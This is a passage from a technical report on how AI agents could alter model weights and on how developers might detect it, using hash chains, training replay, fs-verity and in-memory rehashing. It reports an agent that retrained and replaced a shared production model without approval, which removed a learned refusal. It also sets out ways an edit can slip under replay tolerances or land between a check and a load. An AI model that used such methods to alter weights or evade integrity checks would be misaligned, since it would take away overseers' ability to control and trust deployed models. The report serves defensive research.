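Irregular also examined what such training can do besides fixing the application. In one demonstration, the updated model absorbed sensitive information and later reproduced it without access to the original source. If an agent trains on a log file that contains a password, for example, anyone who can question the model may be able to get the password, even if the file's access controls would block them. In another, the agent's training removed a refusal that the model had learned. Both changes affected every service and coding agent that used the model, so the next agent to work on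 the system would have lost the refusal too.

The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary work, because Irregular picked a task for which retraining is a sensible fix and gave the agent everything it needed to do it. A human engineer might well have chosen the same fix, though most would probably have asked before replacing a model that other services depended on.

### What would have stopped it

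The agent had permission for every step it took, so only a protection that also limited authorised users could have helped. Write-once storage would still have let the agent save its new model under a new name, but the company could later have gone back to the intact original.

A signature check would have kept the new model out of service if the server accepted only models signed by a release service that the agent couldn't use. A provenance record would have kept it out only if the company also required a person to approve anything an agent had trained.

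Safety tests before release would probably have caught the lost refusal if they had included requests of that kind. The memorised information is harder to find because testers would have to know what to ask for.

The most useful control is therefore on deploying a finished checkpoint. Irregular recommends that companies decide whether a task allows the agent to change the model, and how they will evaluate and approve the result. If an agent can train a model but can't deploy it, an engineer decides whether to use the new version. This adds little work, since a company replaces its production model much less often than it changes its code.

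Developers' ratings of misalignment risk, such as the one Anthropic raised from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, are a poor guide to this danger. The kelp agent replaced its model while trying to do the job it had been given, which didn't require any goals of its own, so a perfectly loyal agent could make the same unapproved change.

### Editing a model without training it

Fine-tuning is fairly conspicuous because a training job occupies GPUs and usually appears in a log. An agent can avoid both by editing the weights directly. The edits that Banerjee and Aarne considered easy to spot were crude, but in November 2026 several groups reported far more precise ones.

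Rikiya Takehi and three MIT colleagues started this work with the blog post *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of small neural networks and asked it to explain them, repair them or write new ones, all without training. Their best-known result concerns Qwen3.5-0.8B, an open language model with about 800 million weights. This model tends to repeat the same reasoning until it reaches its 32,768-token limit, so it often gives no answer.

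*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) describes how Astra fixed the looping. Astra could run the model on only 50 batches of practice problems. It traced the looping to one direction in the model's internal activity, produced by two of the model's layers.

A direction in this model is a list of 1,024 numbers. Each neuron in a layer adds its own list of 1,024 numbers, called an output column, to the model's internal activity. If part of a column points in the looping direction, an editor can subtract that part and leave the rest. With three numbers instead of 1,024, the calculation could look like this:

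```
old column           (3, 4, 1)
looping direction    (1, 0, 0)
new column           (3, 4, 1) − 3 × (1, 0, 0)  =  (0, 4, 1)
```

Astra edited 64 columns in each of the two layers. That makes 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

Kundu repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 5.5 and got similar results:

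| Benchmark | Edited by GPT-6 Astra | Edited by Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 7.9% to 48.1% | 6.7% to 58.1% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.8% to 67.1% | 11.6% to 68.2% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% to 62.3% | 22.2% to 54.2% |

Opus fixed the looping by changing weights at the model's output instead of the two layers. It made the model less likely to write "Wait" and more likely to end its reasoning. It also rescaled the final norm, a small layer just before the model chooses its next token, which makes that choice more random and helps the model get out of a loop.

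Rescaling only the final norm raised the MATH-500 score from 6.7% to between 20.9% and 22.1%. The final norm has just 1,024 weights (about 2 KB), or about one in every 780,000 of the model's weights. A check of only the two layers that Astra edited would have missed this change.

The edits were also cheap. All ten of Kundu's experiments, including several on game-playing networks, cost $83 in fees for using Claude.

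### Removing an obstacle or adding an ability

Astra's edit raised the score mostly by letting the model finish more of its answers, not by making it much better at mathematics. The share of answers that finished before reaching the token limit rose from 7% to 67%. Gemma 3 270M, another small model, rarely loops, and Astra's edits barely changed its score. Claude's attempt on it in Kundu's replication lowered the score by 0.8 points, which is within the margin of error. Takehi's team concluded that an edit can remove an obstacle to using an ability the model already has but can't add an ability it lacks.

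Hennara, Hreden and colleagues (2026) tested that conclusion on harder cases in *Edits Without Abilities*. They had Claude Opus 5.5 edit Qwen3.5-0.8B, which can also read images, in twelve runs covering five kinds of handwriting and document reading as well as visual mathematics. The final test questions were on a separate machine that the agent couldn't reach.

Some scores improved a good deal. On English documents, the character error rate fell from 0.67 to 0.36 because the edit made the model less likely to start its answers in web-page format. On English handwriting, the word error rate fell by 40% but the character error rate hardly changed, because the edit made the model put a space before each punctuation mark, as the reference answers do.

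Arabic handwriting was a better test because the model barely knows the script. The agent calculated that even a perfect boost to the model's preferred token would raise the probability of the correct token only from 0.269 to 0.30. One run reduced the character error rate from 0.82 to 0.66 by making the model more consistent at transcribing text it could already partly read. A second run, in which the agent could test the model more often, raised the error rate to 0.90.

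In the mathematics runs, the agent made the model worse while trying to help, which matters for safety. Answers were limited to 256 tokens, and about two-thirds of them were cut off there, so the agent edited the model to be concise. The score on held-out practice questions rose by 4.3 points, so by the agent's own measurements the edit had worked. But the score on the final test fell from 24.8% to 17.1%, because harder questions needed the reasoning that the edit had removed.

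Edits can add abilities, though this is unusual. *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote new skills into small language models by adding neurons and attention heads (parts that move information between tokens) to existing layers. The edited models handled six narrow reasoning tasks, such as working out whether a logical expression is true. For some tasks the agent followed a manual of designs that had worked before, but for two it designed the additions itself. The new skills didn't make the models better in general.

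The added parts output exactly zero unless the prompt calls for the skill, so on unrelated text the altered model computes the same thing as the original. No number of ordinary test prompts can therefore reveal them. In this case, though, the added neurons make the layers larger, which a simple check of the weight tables' dimensions would normally show.

Models can also edit their own weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a model became better at mathematics over several successive rewrites of itself. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) extends the method to agents that act in an environment. After editing their own weights, these agents completed more tasks in fewer steps.

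In all these studies, the researchers asked for the edit. Irregular's agent was free to choose its method and used fine-tuning, the standard one. As editing weights directly becomes more familiar and reliable, an agent given the same vague instruction could do that instead, and there would be no training job for the company to notice.

### How reliable the edits are

Agents still fail at much of this work. Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, tested five models on 42 tasks that involve reading or changing weights without training. Each task gets a score between 0 and 1:

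```
score = G × e^(−2.23 D) × (1 − 0.1 U) × (1 − 0.1 C)
```

G is the share of the possible improvement that the agent achieved, and D is the loss of performance on other benchmarks. U and C are the shares of the editing and computing budgets that it used. An edit that fully fixes the fault but costs 10% elsewhere scores 0.8, or about 0.65 if it also uses up both budgets. The average scores for three of the models were:

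| Task | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek v4-flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading what a network does | 0.744 | 0.928 | 0.470 |
| Repairing a network | 0.404 | 0.571 | 0.187 |
| Recognising an impossible edit | 0.492 | 0.260 | 0.181 |
| Writing a network from nothing | 0.829 | 0.863 | 0.000 |
| Compressing a network without data | 0.207 | 0.220 | 0.238 |

GPT-6.1 Sol skipped four of the 13 repair tasks, all of them about reasoning loops, so its repair score isn't quite comparable with Opus's. On the 38 tasks that both models attempted, GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 0.568 overall and Opus 0.546. These scores may be too low, because the benchmark gives zero to any run that its monitoring flags for possible rule-breaking, such as secretly training the network, until a person has reviewed it. Nobody had yet reviewed the flagged runs, which included 11 of Opus's 77.

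The strong results came from small networks, such as ones that play simple video games. Agents that tried to repair language models mostly failed to fix the fault without harming other abilities. This somewhat supports relying on behavioural tests, because clumsy edits tend to leave damage that ordinary tests can find.

The networks in WeightBench range from 2,000 to 7 billion weights. A trillion-weight model would be more than 140 times as large as the biggest of these, and there is no comparable evidence on whether agents can precisely edit a model that large. Size may not be much of an obstacle to some kinds of edit. Fogel and colleagues planted their backdoor in a 176-billion-weight model by changing 0.019% of its weights, though they did this by training those weights.

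In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) kept their networks small so that size couldn't explain a failure. GPT-6 Astra passed 83% of 1,461 attempts, including all 448 in which the weights alone determined the answer. Of its 243 failures, 241 involved networks trained on data, and most of those also depended on real data that Astra hadn't seen. Astra passed 66% of attempts at targeted edits, such as making a classifier of 20 pet breeds mistake one breed for another without changing its other answers.

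*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), from the Alan Turing Institute, points to the same weakness. It confirmed that Astra can write a network that plays the game Breakout well, but the networks Astra wrote to recognise handwritten digits got only 50% right. Comparing each image with the average picture of each digit gets 82%, and training a network gets 97%. Breakout has a strategy that fits into a few rules, which Astra could translate into weights, but there are no such rules for recognising digits or for most of what a language model does.

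These limits may not last. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani also tested a successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 30 of the attempts that were hardest for GPT-6 Astra, and it did much better.

### Finding an edit by reading the weights

The same skill could help defenders, if an AI inspector can read a model's weights and recognise signs of tampering. Weights that an agent writes from scratch are easy to recognise. Goworek and colleagues found that only 4% of the weights in one of Astra's Breakout networks were nonzero, and some were as large as 1,000. In a trained network of the same design, nearly all the weights were nonzero and none reached 9. Two AI models translated Astra's network back into ordinary code that made the same move in all 49,189 game positions tested.

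Tampering with a trained language model is harder to see, because the altered weights sit among hundreds of millions of ordinary ones. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra the weights of two small language models as text, with no means of running code, and told it that one of the two was poisoned. They ran similar tests on adapters, which are small sets of weights that people add to a model to change its behaviour:

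| What Astra had to find | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Model poisoned throughout its training | 10 of 10 |
| Model poisoned by extra training at the end | 7 of 10 |
| Adapter that always lies or runs a scam | 23 of 32 |
| Adapter with a backdoor | 30 of 64 |

Guessing would give seven or more correct answers out of ten about one time in six, so that result is weak. It would give 23 or more out of 32 only about one time in a hundred. For backdoored adapters, Astra did no better than chance. It never identified a trigger or described what a malicious model would do. A real inspection would be harder, since the inspector wouldn't know that exactly one of two models was bad.

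Edits made without training may be easier to detect. *TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents have also implanted hidden behaviour by editing weights directly, and that an AI inspector flagged every altered model from its weights alone, with no false alarms. One likely reason is that a direct edit concentrates its changes in a few places, whereas extra training spreads tiny changes over all the weights. But this was a single study of small models, and the detector in *Lazare, veni foras*, which also looked for direct edits, was less reliable.

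Inspectors can also be confidently wrong about a model's history. In his replication, Kundu showed Claude Opus 5.5 parts of three small language models and asked what language each had learned. It answered English all 15 times, although one model had learned Python code and another Japanese in Roman letters. In another test, it correctly picked which of two fine-tuned models was sycophantic, meaning inclined to flatter or agree with the user, six times out of six. Astra had failed all four attempts at a similar task. Because results vary so much between inspectors and questions, inspection is a poor substitute for a provenance record.

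Inspection works much better with an intact original to subtract from the current weights. Astra's repair of Qwen3.5-0.8B would show up in the difference as a single pattern in each of two layers. Without the original, the edit that rescaled the final norm could be very hard to notice, because multiplying all the weights in a layer by the same number leaves their proportions unchanged and the file doesn't record their original size.

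### Why tests can't replace hashes

If an edit raised a model's mathematics score by 40 points overnight, someone would probably investigate, but smaller effects are hard to distinguish from random variation. For a model that answers 80% of 1,000 questions correctly, the margin of error is about 2.5 points either way, so a test of that size can't reliably detect a loss of one or two points. An edit that takes effect only when triggered may not change the score at all.

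A hash comparison has no such threshold. It would reveal the rescaled norm, a change of about 2 KB, as surely as Astra's edit, which changed about 256 KB. The developer doesn't need to know what kind of edit to look for, and a more skilful agent can't make its edit harder to detect this way. An AI inspector is most useful where there is no reference hash, for example when a company downloads an unsigned model.

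Irregular's fine-tune needs a different check, because a new model is supposed to have a new hash. A mismatch with the old hash shows only that the model has changed, and the company still has to decide whether to accept the replacement. It needs to test the new model, and the agent that made the change shouldn't be able to see the questions or run the tests itself. Hennara and colleagues discovered that their agent had made the model worse at mathematics, but only because they had kept the final test on another machine. A company relying on the agent's own figures would have released the worse model.

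## Can weights be checked while training is still changing them?

A hash comparison works only on a file that should stay the same. Training changes nearly every weight at every step, so a run with ten-second steps produces 8,640 sets of weights a day. Nobody can know the right hash for any of them in advance. The developer can hash only what the run produced, which may already include an agent's edit.

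If an agent alters a checkpoint after the training job saves it and before the job loads it again, a hash comparison will catch the change. If the agent changes the weights while the job is training between checkpoints, the developer can detect it only by repeating that part of the training or noticing that the run hasn't gone as expected.

### Linking each stretch to the next

A job that restarts after a failure should begin with exactly the weights and optimizer state that it last saved. The hash at the start of each stretch must therefore equal the hash at the end of the one before. Suppose the records for three stretches are as follows, with invented hashes:

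```
             start    end
stretch 1    3f0a     91c7
stretch 2    91c7     d25e
stretch 3    77b4     08e1
```

Stretch 3 should have started from `d25e`, so something altered or replaced the checkpoint while the job was down. The developer can discard stretch 3 and resume from an intact copy of `d25e`. The Meta run failed 419 times in 54 days, which would have given an agent almost eight chances a day to tamper with a checkpoint this way.

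An agent that can edit the records could change `77b4` to `d25e`. To prevent this, each record can include the hash of the previous record, so that changing one record changes the hashes of all later ones. The developer then needs to keep only the latest hash out of the agent's reach. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) uses a chain like this for fine-tuning jobs that a client pays another company to run.

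Hashing and recording added less than 1% to the training time in their tests, but those were LoRA jobs, which have few changing weights to hash. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) hashed the full state of a 1.6-billion-weight model at every step, which took about six seconds each time. The chain needs a hash only when the job saves a checkpoint, so most developers could avoid hashing at every step.

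The hash chain doesn't cover changes in GPU memory. After an ordinary save, the job keeps using the weights in memory instead of reloading the file. If an agent edits those weights just after the save, the next hash will include the edit and every link in the chain will still match.

### Repeating a stretch of training

Replay can find such a change. It works as follows:

1. The developer takes the checkpoint from the start of the stretch and compares its hash with the chain.
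2. A separate job restores the complete state: the weights, the optimizer's running averages, the random-number generator, and the positions in the learning-rate schedule and the data.
3. The job loads the recorded code and settings, after confirming that the code and data match the approved versions.
4. It trains for the same number of steps on the same batches in the same order.
5. The developer compares the result with the checkpoint recorded at the end of the stretch.

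If the second step leaves anything out, an honest run will fail the comparison.

In this example, a model has one weight, which starts at 2 and shrinks by 10% at each step. Each stretch has two steps. Between the two steps of stretch 2, an agent adds 0.5 to the weight.

| Stretch | Recorded start | Recorded end | End after replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.000 | 1.620 | 1.620 |
| 2 | 1.620 | 1.762 | 1.312 |
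| 3 | 1.762 | 1.427 | 1.427 |

Stretch 3 passes because the job trained correctly from the weights it had, even though those weights were wrong. Replay therefore finds an edit only if the developer replays the stretch in which it happened. A replay that finds an edit also identifies the last good checkpoint.

Xia and colleagues tried this on a 7-billion-weight model, saving a checkpoint every five steps. They planted three faults in a 100-step run: a false loss (the measured error), a false distance moved by the weights, and a skipped update. A random draw selected ten steps to check, including the one with the false distance. The recorded distance was zero, but replaying the step gave about 0.085, so the checking program rejected the run. Separate checks of the other two steps also caught their faults.

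Replay doesn't reveal poisoned data that the record lists truthfully, because it trains on the same documents.

Reinforcement learning is harder to replay because the model generates its own training data. The developer could save the model's answers and replay only the weight updates, but that wouldn't show whether the model gave those answers. Repeating the answers as well requires the serving program and the training program to produce results that match to the last bit. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes a way to do this even when the two programs split the model over different numbers of GPUs. *Reproducibility*, from the makers of the popular serving program vLLM, gives settings for exactly repeatable reinforcement learning, with a 0.5-billion-weight model as the example.

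### Proof-of-learning and the attacks on it

In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed replaying parts of a model's training to settle who owns it. The owner logs checkpoints, batches and settings during training, and a judge repeats some of the steps. A thief who has only the final weights would have to fabricate a log that passes this check, which they argued takes at least as much work as training the model. To save computing time, the judge mainly replays the steps that changed the weights most.

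Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, adapted the idea so that governments could check whether companies were following rules on training. AI chips would save snapshots of the weights at random times, and the company would have to supply a "training transcript" that leads to each snapshot. Also in 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed proof-of-training-data, which aims to verify what data a model was trained on. Shavit pointed out that a company is a tougher opponent than a thief, because it knows the true training history and may be willing to spend more on faking a different one than the training run itself cost. He left a provably secure method as an open problem.

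Researchers soon found ways to defeat the original scheme. If the rule for choosing steps is fixed, an attacker can work out which ones the judge will probably skip. An attacker could also hide the first half of a long run by presenting the second half as a complete run. Shavit would prevent this by requiring every run to start from random numbers generated from a short seed. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) discusses a subtler attack, in which someone replaces the logged data with other data that produce almost the same updates.

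A developer checking its own agents has some advantages over a judge or a government. It already has the code, data and checkpoints, and a separate service can record the training run as it happens, which makes it harder for an agent to invent a history afterwards. But the trick with substituted data works because the judge accepts results that are only approximately right, and a developer may have to accept such results too.

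### Why two runs of the same training differ

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of a sum can affect the total. With three significant digits, for example:

```
(1000 + 4) + 4  =  1000 + 4  =  1000
1000 + (4 + 4)  =  1000 + 8  =  1010
```

A GPU divides a long sum among thousands of parallel workers and can combine their results in a different order from one run to the next. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on a large Chinese model, traces the problem mainly to the backward pass, which calculates how each weight contributed to the error. The order may also change with the GPU model or the number of GPUs.

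Using the same random seed doesn't guarantee identical weights. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility* treats seeded training and bit-for-bit identical training as separate goals. The differences begin in the last digits and can grow because each step starts from the previous step's weights. In *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026), a study of small language models, the loss differed by up to about 0.02 between runs with the same seed and settings.

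Hashes can't show whether two checkpoints are close, so the developer has to keep the whole checkpoint from the end of the stretch, measure its distance from the replayed one, and accept any distance within a tolerance. According to *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), the tolerance has to be larger than the distance between honest replays but much smaller than the distance between runs with different randomness.

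An edit can hide within that tolerance. Suppose honest replays of an 800-million-weight model differ by 0.00001 per weight, and the developer allows twice the resulting distance. An agent then changes 131,072 weights, as many as GPT-6 Astra changed in its repair of Qwen, by 0.001 each:

```
honest difference    0.00001 × √800,000,000     =  0.28
tolerance            2 × 0.28                   =  0.57
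edit                 0.001 × √131,072           =  0.36
both together        √(0.28² + 0.36²)           =  0.46
```

The altered checkpoint passes, although each edited weight moved 100 times as far as it would in an honest replay. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) makes the general point that a distance reduces all the weights to one number, so several different checkpoints can fall below the limit. Comparing the weights one by one would expose this edit. But an agent that knew how much weights usually differ between replays could spread smaller changes over more weights and add to them in later stretches of training.

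The first signs of corruption can be very small. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug at ByteDance that corrupted a few numbers on one GPU in a training run on about a thousand. The loss at first changed by only 0.00001, and engineers searched for five days without finding the cause. An existing tool that relies on tolerances detected 11 of the study's 20 faults and missed the smallest. All of these faults were accidents, and an agent trying to avoid detection could presumably make its changes harder to find.

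### Making training exactly repeatable

In deterministic training, the program fixes the order of every sum, so an honest replay gives exactly the same bits. The developer then needs no tolerance and can compare the result with a stored hash instead of a stored checkpoint. Google's PaLM, a large language model from 2022, could resume from any checkpoint with identical results. *DASH* (2026) describes deterministic training as increasingly standard in industry, where its main use is finding bugs.

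Checking by replay works on fairly large models. Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 steps on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, and every result matched exactly. But with a 7-billion-weight model, their system took 13% longer than ordinary training on passages of 512 tokens and 50% longer on passages of 2,048. On the 16,000-GPU cluster from the storage example, which costs about $23 million a month, these slowdowns would add $3 million to $11.5 million to the cost of a month's training.

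Better software may reduce this slowdown. *DASH* reports that a deterministic version of the attention calculation can cut throughput by up to 37.9%, and it offers a schedule that makes the backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast. DeepSeek rewrote the main calculations for its model and reports "minimal performance overhead". This is the most relevant evidence for leading companies, because it comes from a company with its own specialist programmers and a very large model, but it would be more convincing if DeepSeek had given a figure.

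Exact replay normally requires the same type of GPU and the same software. Donaghy and colleagues removed that restriction with a training program that fixes the order of every addition across the whole cluster. A single machine, even one with an Apple laptop chip, can then repeat the work of all 48 GPUs one after another and get the same bits. The program was about five times as slow as a well-optimised ordinary one, which would make it far too expensive for a leading company's largest runs. But a company that checks its own training can keep some matching GPUs instead.

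Two other methods place less burden on training. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) works out how several generations of NVIDIA GPUs round and add, and can reproduce their matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor. Matrix multiplications make up most, but not all, of the work in training. *Verde* (2025), an earlier method, records how the original run rounded certain results so that a replay can round them the same way. For a 1.5-billion-weight model, this record takes up 18 MB per step, or about 156 GB a day with ten-second steps.

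Determinism is also easy to break, for example by upgrading a software library. Zhou and colleagues therefore control only the common causes of variation and treat any remaining difference as a possible fault. Their tool compares two runs using fingerprints of the numbers passing between parts of the model. ByteDance engineers have used it on jobs with up to 512 chips, and it usually slowed them by 25% to 45%.

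The tool would need a stronger fingerprint to catch a deliberate change. It combines the numbers with XOR, which is fast but has no collision resistance. In the simplest version, flipping the same bit in two of the numbers leaves the fingerprint unchanged. A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 would make it infeasible to find a change that keeps the same fingerprint.

A mismatch also doesn't prove tampering, because faulty hardware can cause one. Zhou and colleagues found 21 machines that silently produced wrong results even though all had passed the manufacturers' health checks. A developer who gets a mismatch should replay the stretch again on different machines. If the second replay agrees with the first, the recorded checkpoint is wrong, because of either an edit or a faulty chip in the original run. If the second replay agrees with the recorded checkpoint, the fault was probably in the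 first replay.

### The odds of a spot check

Replaying a whole run costs about as much as the run itself, so developers would normally replay a random sample. If they replay a share q of the stretches, an altered stretch escapes with probability 1 − q. If an agent altered k stretches, all of them escape with probability of about (1 − q)^k, so the chance of catching at least one is:

```
1 − (1 − q)^k
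```

| Altered stretches | Replay 1% | Replay 5% | Replay 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 67% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% | 99% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | Almost 100% |

These figures assume exact replay. With a tolerance, the developer could replay the right stretch and still accept the edit.

Replaying a 5% sample of the run is affordable. Hourly checkpoints divide a month of training into 720 stretches, and replaying one takes an hour on the 16,000 GPUs and costs $32,000, so replaying 36 of them costs about $1.2 million. Sampling works well against an agent that has to interfere repeatedly, for example because further training keeps weakening its change, but badly against one that needs to interfere only once, as was the case for some of the edits to small models. To have a 95% chance of catching a single edit, the developer would have to replay 95% of the run.

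A 5% risk might deter an employee who would lose a job over it, but there is little reason to assume it would deter an AI agent.

Later stages of training are often short enough to replay in full. At two dollars per GPU-hour, a fine-tune that runs on 100 GPUs for a day costs $4,800 to repeat. An edit made late also has less training after it that might undo it. It would therefore be sensible to replay all of the safety training and other late fine-tuning, but only a sample of the base training.

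The odds hold only if the agent can't predict the draw. Xia and colleagues' design fixes the records first, then takes random numbers from a public service that releases them at set times. They make the draw after training ends. That would be too late for a run that lasts months, because many of the checkpoints needed for replay would be gone. *SciCheck* (2026), a system for verifying scientific models, hashes the checkpoints from each pass through the data and then keeps only the stretches drawn for checking. A developer that keeps hourly checkpoints for two days could similarly draw each morning from the previous day's stretches.

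### Loss curves and optimizer state

Training jobs already log the loss, so checking it takes almost no extra work, but it reveals little beyond crude damage. The bug at ByteDance at first changed the loss by only 0.00001, while untampered reruns in *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* differed by up to 2,000 times as much. The models were different, so the comparison is rough.

The logs may be more useful for choosing which steps to replay. Xia and colleagues ranked steps by how unusual their changes in loss and weights were, then drew most of their sample from the top 15%. In runs where they had secretly quadrupled the learning rate (which controls the size of each update) at some steps, the top group contained 9 of the 15 altered steps. In runs with skipped updates, it contained only 1 of 15, fewer than the roughly two expected from random selection.

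In a related experiment on a smaller model, the ranking cut the time needed to check for learning-rate changes by 49% to 67%. But when skipped updates all fell outside the top group, checking for them took 38% longer than with a purely random sample. These comparisons also used sample sizes chosen with knowledge of which steps were bad, which a real developer wouldn't have. So the ranking should direct only some of the replays, and the rest should stay random.

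Another check that takes little compute relies on the optimizer. Donaghy and colleagues note that Adam-type optimizers scale their updates so that the size depends mainly on the learning rate. If the rate is 0.0001, a weight moves by at most about 0.0001 in one step, or 0.036 in an hour of 360 steps. The developer can subtract each hourly checkpoint from the next and look for weights that moved further. A jump of 0.1 would be strong evidence of a direct edit, but this check would miss the change of 0.001 in the earlier example.

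The saved running averages allow a more exact check of the last step before each save. Adam calculates its update from these averages, so anyone who also has the weights from one step earlier can recompute the saved weights without the training data. This would expose an agent that edited the weights in memory between the last update and the save, but not one that made the same edit a few steps earlier.

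## Can weights be changed after the check has passed?

Yes. A hash comparison shows only what a file contained when the checking program read it. An agent can change the weights afterwards, either on disk before the server loads them or in GPU memory while the model runs.

### Between the check and the load

Suppose a server stores a 2 TB model on a local disk that reads 5 GB per second. The server reads the whole model once to hash it and again to load it. Each read takes 400 seconds, so the server loads each shard about 400 seconds after checking it. An agent that can write to the disk could replace a shard in that time, and the log would still show that the model had passed the check.

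Spoczynski and Melara point out that slow checks increase this risk, because companies save the results and reuse them. If an agent edits a file after it was checked, the saved result doesn't cover the edit.

The simplest fix is to read the model once into memory that the agent can't write to, hash it there and load that same copy. This doesn't work with NVIDIA's GPUDirect, which speeds up loading by sending files straight from storage to the GPU, so a check on the CPU would have to read a separate copy. Gan and Ghodsi's GPU hashing avoids this problem, but they assume that any tampering happens before the weights reach GPU memory.

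### Checking every block as it is read

Linux can check a file piece by piece as programs read it. One feature, dm-verity, protects a whole read-only disk or partition. The Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* page describes a Merkle tree over small blocks, typically 4,096 bytes each. With SHA-256, each block of the tree holds 128 hashes, so five levels are enough for 2 TB. When a program asks for a block, the kernel (the core of the operating system) hashes it and checks the hash against the tree. If the hash doesn't match, the program gets an error instead of the altered data.

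A related feature, fs-verity, protects single files on a disk that otherwise accepts writes. Once someone turns it on for a file, nobody can open that file for writing. The kernel can also report the file's hash almost instantly, however large the file is. A server could compare that hash with a signed one, then load the file while the kernel checks each block it reads. The manifest would need to list this hash as well, because fs-verity computes it differently from an ordinary SHA-256 hash.

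The overhead of fs-verity is modest. According to Debian's *fsverity.rst*, its hash tree takes up about 1/127 of the file's size, or 16 GB for a 2 TB model. Reading a file from start to finish stays fast because the kernel has usually checked the relevant part of the tree already, but jumping around in the file is slower. A bigger drawback for AI companies is that fs-verity doesn't support direct I/O (reads that skip the operating system's file cache), so using fs-verity would probably cancel much of the benefit of GPUDirect. It also works only on local file systems so far, so it suits a server's own disk but not the shared store where training jobs save checkpoints.

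An agent with root privileges has several ways around both features:

- It can delete a file protected by fs-verity and put another in its place. An older version of the Linux kernel documentation's *fs-verity* page warns that the built-in signature check doesn't stop someone from swapping protected files. The server has to compare the hash with the one it expects for that particular file.
- It can add its own certificate to the list that the kernel trusts for fs-verity signatures.
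- It can set up dm-verity again with a different root hash, unless the hash comes from a start-up process that the agent can't change.
- It can turn on `ignore_corruption`, a dm-verity option that logs bad blocks but still lets programs read them.

Another option, `check_at_most_once`, saves work by checking each block only the first time a program reads it. According to the documentation, this misses tampering that happens while the system is running. Neither feature rechecks data already in memory, where a served model stays nearly all the time.

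### Rewriting a loaded model

Stojaczyk and Tinoco demonstrated this kind of change on a small language model in *Hands Off* (October 2026). They asked the model the same question twice and got answers with opposite meanings, although the checkpoint on disk hadn't changed. Before the second answer, a malicious library imported by the program rewrote some of the weights in GPU memory. It opened no files to do this, so security tools that watch for file access, new processes and network traffic had nothing to report.

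Stojaczyk and Tinoco work for Stealthium, which sells software to detect such changes, and their model was tiny. But the method would very likely work on a larger one, because a serving program has to be able to write to its own weights, and every library it imports has the same privileges. In April 2026, attackers got into `lightning`, a popular training library, and two versions of it stole passwords and keys as soon as a program imported them.

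If the serving program accepts new weights while it runs, as reinforcement learning requires, an agent can replace the model by sending an ordinary request, without a malicious library. Production servers rarely need this feature, so companies should turn it off there.

### Flipping bits in GPU memory

An agent might also change weights that it has no permission to write to. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads some rows of a memory chip so rapidly that bits flip in neighbouring rows. The attacker only has to run a program on the same GPU as the model.

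Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, produced the first such flips on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000, and aimed them at five image-recognition models. The damage depended almost entirely on which bit flipped. These are the results for one of the models, ResNet50:

| Bit that flipped in one weight | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Highest exponent bit | 80.26% | 0.08% |
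| A bit in the fraction | 80.26% | 80.24% |

The first row is the worst result from 50 attempts, each of which hit a different weight. On average, though, eight attempts were enough to destroy a model's accuracy.

Random bit flips usually do little damage. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) reports that up to 64 random flips left the median accuracy of most models almost unchanged. The same number of flips, confined to the few weights stored at high precision, reduced four language models to guessing in at least 81.5% of runs. Random flips can occasionally do severe damage. In *Rotated Robustness* (2026), flipping three bits in every 10,000 ruined a small language model in 26 of 500 trials. An attacker who knows the weights needs very few flips. *BitFlipScope* (2025) cites a software test in which three chosen flips cut the accuracy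 of an 8-billion-weight Llama model from 67.3% to zero.

The standard defence in 2025 was error-correcting memory, which repairs single flipped bits. It slowed AI programs on the A6000 by 3% to 10%. Error correction is no longer enough on that type of GPU. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) caused up to 500 times as many flips as the best earlier attack, including some that error correction couldn't repair. It also used flips to gain extra privileges on an A6000 with error correction turned on. That is more worrying than the loss of accuracy, because an agent with enough privileges can make any change to the weights.

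All of these flips were on workstation GPUs. The 2025 tests found none on the A100, a data-centre GPU that uses a different kind of memory, which is also used in the GPUs that run the largest models. A model that has dropped to random guessing is also easy to notice. For now, bit flips look useful for sabotaging a model or breaking into a server, but poorly suited to giving a model new goals.

### Rehashing a running model every hour

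A company can hash the weights in GPU memory at intervals. Serving programs often rearrange the weights as they load them, so the bytes in memory may not match the file. The company therefore needs a second reference hash, taken from memory right after a verified load. Schulz and colleagues would also include the computation graph in continuous checks.

Suppose a server answers 50 requests per second and rehashes its weights on the hour. An agent edits them at 13:05. The 14:00 check finds a mismatch, but by then the altered model has given 165,000 answers over 55 minutes. After reloading a clean copy, the company has to review everything the model did since 13:00, the last time the hash matched.

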